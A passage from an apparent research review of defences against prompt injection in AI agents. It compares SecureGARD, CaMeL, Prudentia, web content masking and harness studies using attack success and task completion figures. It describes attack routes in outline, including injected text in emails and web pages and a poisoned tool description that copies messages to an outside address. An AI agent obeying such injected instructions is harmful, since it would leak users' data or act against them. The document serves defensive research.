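On AgentDojo, the observed attack success rate was 0% for all five models. The share of users' tasks that the agents completed while under attack ranged from 28.0% to 69.8%. In this test, the security came from the control, and greater capability only helped the agents complete more tasks.

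The control also had a price, which was higher for the better of the two models in the main comparison.

| | GPT-4o-mini | Qwen3.8-Flash |
|---|---|---|
| ASR, no defence | 27.3% | 2.8% |
| ASR, SecureGARD | 0% | 0% |
| Ordinary tasks completed, no defence | 67.4% | 87.3% |
| Ordinary tasks completed, SecureGARD | 58.8% | 61.4% |
| Ordinary tasks completed, CaMeL | 30.3% | 29.1% |

Without a defence, Qwen3.8-Flash completed about 20 percentage points more of the ordinary tasks than GPT-4o-mini. With SecureGARD, its lead was less than three points. Adding SecureGARD to Qwen would lower its task completion by about 26 points and its attack success rate from 2.8% to zero, which might be worthwhile for payments but not for drafting replies. CaMeL did much worse in this comparison than in its developers' tests. The models and set-up were different, and researchers have less reason to tune a rival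 system than their own.

The rules for classifying actions probably explain only part of the 0% ASR. In 477 attacked runs with GPT-4o-mini, SecureGARD edited at least one tool result in 421. The agent proposed an action that served the attack in only 38 runs, and the rules stopped or delayed such an action in 13. The agent took such an action in 26 runs but never completed the attacker's goal. Some of these attacks may have failed because GPT-4o-mini is a weak model. The other four models also had an ASR of 0%, but the paper doesn't give this breakdown for them.

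The test also used a fixed set of attacks, so nobody tried to write new ones that would survive the editing. Even for attacks of the same kind, zero successes in 477 independent runs would be compatible with a true success rate of up to about 0.8% at the 95% confidence level. Xiong, Wen and colleagues warn that an observed rate of zero is not a guarantee.

### Fewer requests for approval

A stronger model may also be better at planning its work to follow security rules. Kolluri and colleagues built an agent called Prudentia, which takes the security policy into account and tries to finish tasks without breaking it. Outside text stays hidden in variables, as in CaMeL, but Prudentia can choose to read a variable's contents. After that, every consequential action needs the user's approval, unless the user has first confirmed that the text is trustworthy. The agent therefore has to decide whether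 it needs to read an email, and which steps to finish before doing so.

The table shows the share of AgentDojo's ordinary tasks that each model completed. The ordinary agent has to ask for approval before every consequential action.

| Model | Ordinary agent, unlimited approvals | Ordinary agent, no approvals | Prudentia, no approvals |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 72.2% | 28.0% | 42.5% |
| o3-mini | 62.5% | 24.3% | 59.1% |
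| o4-mini | 70.1% | 32.8% | 59.4% |
| GPT-5 | 72.3% | 35.1% | 72.7% |

With unlimited approvals, GPT-5 did no better than GPT-4o in the ordinary agent. Under Prudentia's policy, its task completion rate without user help was 30 percentage points higher than GPT-4o's. An ordinary capability test would not have shown this advantage.

For GPT-5, Prudentia also reduced approvals across all completed tasks from 52 to about 7. This could improve security in practice, because people who receive constant requests tend to approve them without looking. But each remaining request can matter more. If an email lists ten jobs, the user can confirm the whole email once instead of approving ten actions. A user who wrongly confirms an email containing an attack loses protection for everything that follows.

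Kolluri and colleagues ran no attacks on AgentDojo. They inferred security there from the design, assuming that users would reject any harmful action they were asked to approve. They tested attacks on WASP, a benchmark of copied websites. The attacks diverted the ordinary agent in 14.6% to 61.1% of cases, depending on the model and site, but never diverted Prudentia with any of the four models tested. Prudentia also completed more of the users' tasks in seven of the eight combinations of model and site, because the injected text could no longer disrupt its work. The WASP tasks were easy to protect because an agent can post a comment or upvote a post without reading what strangers have written.

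### Hiding parts of a web page

Web pages are harder to protect than email, because an agent has to look at a page to use it, and the page mixes the site's own buttons with strangers' comments. *Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees* (Nikolić, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that replaces the strangers' content with labelled placeholders before the agent sees the page. To learn something about a hidden comment, the agent asks a separate model, which can answer only with yes or no, a number, a date or a choice from a fixed list, so an attacker can't use the answer to send the agent a message like "log in again at this address".

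On ten purpose-built websites, three agents completed about as many tasks with masking as without it, at 1.05 to 1.84 times the cost. Claude Sonnet 4.6 cost less in absolute terms than the weaker Sonnet 4.5. None of the strengthened WASP attacks succeeded in separate tests. On a real installation of GitLab, a site for software projects, masked agents couldn't answer questions such as what feature a user had requested, because the answer is free text. They could when the user was able to approve the text first.

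An attacker can still corrupt the permitted answers. If the agent asks whether an issue is critical, a hidden instruction can turn a "no" into a "yes". The agent may then act on the wrong issue or repository, even though every step of its plan is unchanged.

The guarantee also requires correct labels. Website owners can mark which parts of their pages come from outsiders, but most don't yet. When a language model inferred the labels from the page's structure, it missed no groups of untrusted elements on Reddit, but missed about 7% on Booking.com and 10% on GitLab. An agent would see anything an attacker wrote in the missed elements, and its safety would then depend on whether its model resisted the attack.

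Tool descriptions are another gap. Kolluri and colleagues assume that users' requests and tools are trustworthy, and leave tool poisoning out of scope. Their policy lets an agent send data if it made the decision without reading untrusted text, or if all the recipients are allowed to read the data. A poisoned tool description counts as trusted text, so if it included an instruction to copy every message to an outside address, the policy would let the agent comply. A stronger model might notice that the instruction is odd, as Claude Opus 4.8 often did in Shaikh and Montaruli's tests.

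### Why two studies disagree about the harness

Two studies seem to have conflicting results on how much the harness affects safety. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) found that the harness accounted for 0.5% of the variation in safety results, while the choice of benchmark accounted for 15.1%. *Harness Matters* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found that GPT-4o avoided the unsafe action in 83.8% of attacks in one harness and 42.9% in another.

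In the first study, which had no attackers, Gringras gave six models questions about bias, truthfulness, excessive refusal and sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear), and scored 60,112 answers. The models answered either directly or through one of three scaffolds. A reason-and-act loop and a group of cooperating agents each lowered the average safety score by 0.8 percentage points. The third scaffold split each question among several workers and lowered the score by 7.3 points, largely because most workers never received the multiple-choice options.

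*Harness Matters* tested web agents built from six harnesses and seven models against malicious user requests, injected instructions and deceptive page designs. The harnesses differed in how they read pages, planned and carried out clicks, all of which can affect whether an attack works. The study also gave each agent a harmless version of every task, and counted a failed attack as a successful defence only if the agent completed the harmless version. Incompetence therefore explains less of the difference in results than it would in a raw attack success rate.

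The two headline figures also measure different things. A share of variance is always small when each result is a yes or no and most of the variation is between individual questions. If one of four set-ups lowers the rate of safe answers by 7.3 percentage points, the difference accounts for only about half a per cent of the variance. Measured the same way, differences between the six harnesses' average defence rates in *Harness Matters* account for roughly 3.5% of the variance, and differences between the seven models' rates for roughly 2%. The harness still mattered more in the second study than in the first, but the gap is much smaller than the headline figures suggest.

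Averages also hide effects that depend on the model. When Gringras split the questions among workers, Claude Opus 4.6's score on sycophancy fell by 16.8 points and Llama 4's rose by 18.8. In *Harness Matters*, Claude Opus 4.5 defended itself better than GPT-4o in five of the six harnesses but worse in the sixth, Agent-E. Both studies support testing the exact combination of model and harness that a deployer plans to use. So does INFUSE, where most successful attacks failed in a different harness.

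A harness that is better at ordinary work can be less safe. Skyvern 2.0 had the highest task completion rate of the six harnesses in *Harness Matters*, but its agents resisted only 58.0% of attacks, compared with 78.2% for Skyvern 1.0. Some harnesses led agents into unsafe actions even when the page contained no injected text. In one case, an agent choosing a course could fill in a credit-card field because it seemed to be part of the form. The choice of harness should make a difference only if the harnesses treat attacks differently, which may be why Shaikh and Montaruli found similar rates in nine frameworks that had no defence against poisoned tools.

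### Whether any model could be good enough

Some researchers argue that improving the model will never be enough to solve prompt injection. David C traced the problem to the model's architecture, which doesn't separate instructions from data. A contributor to OWASP, a non-profit that publishes guidance on software security, also considers the problem architectural and argues that better models can't solve it.

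Franco and Gershenson (2026) reach a similar conclusion from the theory of computation in *Pandora's Toolbox or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified*. They imagine an agent that runs a harmless program and then, if that program ever finishes, runs a dangerous one. The agent is unsafe exactly when the harmless program finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no method can tell, for every program, whether it will finish, so no method can tell, for every such agent, whether it is safe.

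The same reasoning applies to controls outside the model. Franco and Gershenson prove that no automatic filter can block all programs that behave like a given dangerous one and no others. Restricting the agent to a list of approved tools doesn't solve this if the list includes a programming language, because the agent can pass the dangerous program to that tool as data. If developers limit an agent's running time, context and the size of the values it handles, its safety becomes decidable in principle, but the calculation can still take impractically long in the worst case.

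These proofs rule out a perfect test for all agents, but they imply little about any particular agent. An email assistant that can't run arbitrary code needs a filter that compares recipients with a list, not one that can analyze every possible program. An imperfect filter can also be safe if it blocks some harmless actions along with the harmful ones, but agents then complete fewer tasks, as they did under CaMeL and SecureGARD.

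Proving that safety cannot be guaranteed in every case does not show that the rate of successful attacks cannot fall far. Every model in the 2026 Gray Swan competition processed instructions and data in one sequence, yet attack success rates ranged from 0.5% to 8.5%. Franco and Gershenson themselves suggest weaker definitions of safety that allow for low rates. Under one, an agent is safe enough if, on the inputs it is likely to meet, the probability of a dangerous action within a given number of steps stays below a chosen limit. They point out that this definition fails against an attacker who looks for unlikely inputs, and propose another based on how hard it is to construct a dangerous input. Tests with adaptive attackers come closer to the second definition.

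Whether a low hijacking rate is low enough depends on the number of attacks and the damage from each. Suppose a company's assistants read 10,000 malicious messages a year, attackers hijack them 0.1% of the time, and hijacked assistants finish the attack 90% of the time. The company can expect nine completed attacks a year. That may be tolerable if each attack hides an email from a summary, but not if each sends out bank details.

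OpenAI and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by leading AI developers, argue for combining safer models with external controls. In the same example, a check that stopped 95% of the harmful actions would reduce the nine attacks to about one every two years. Anthropic's browser tests also support combining the two, since auto mode stopped nearly all the attacks that still worked on the company's models.

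The 95% can't be taken for granted, because the attacks that get past the model may also be the most likely to get past the check, especially when the check is another language model, which may fail on the same wording. Code that compares an address with a list isn't affected by wording, but it will pass every attack that stays within the policy, such as a request to send a file to someone who is allowed to see it but has no reason to receive it. The model's own judgement is the main protection against those attacks.
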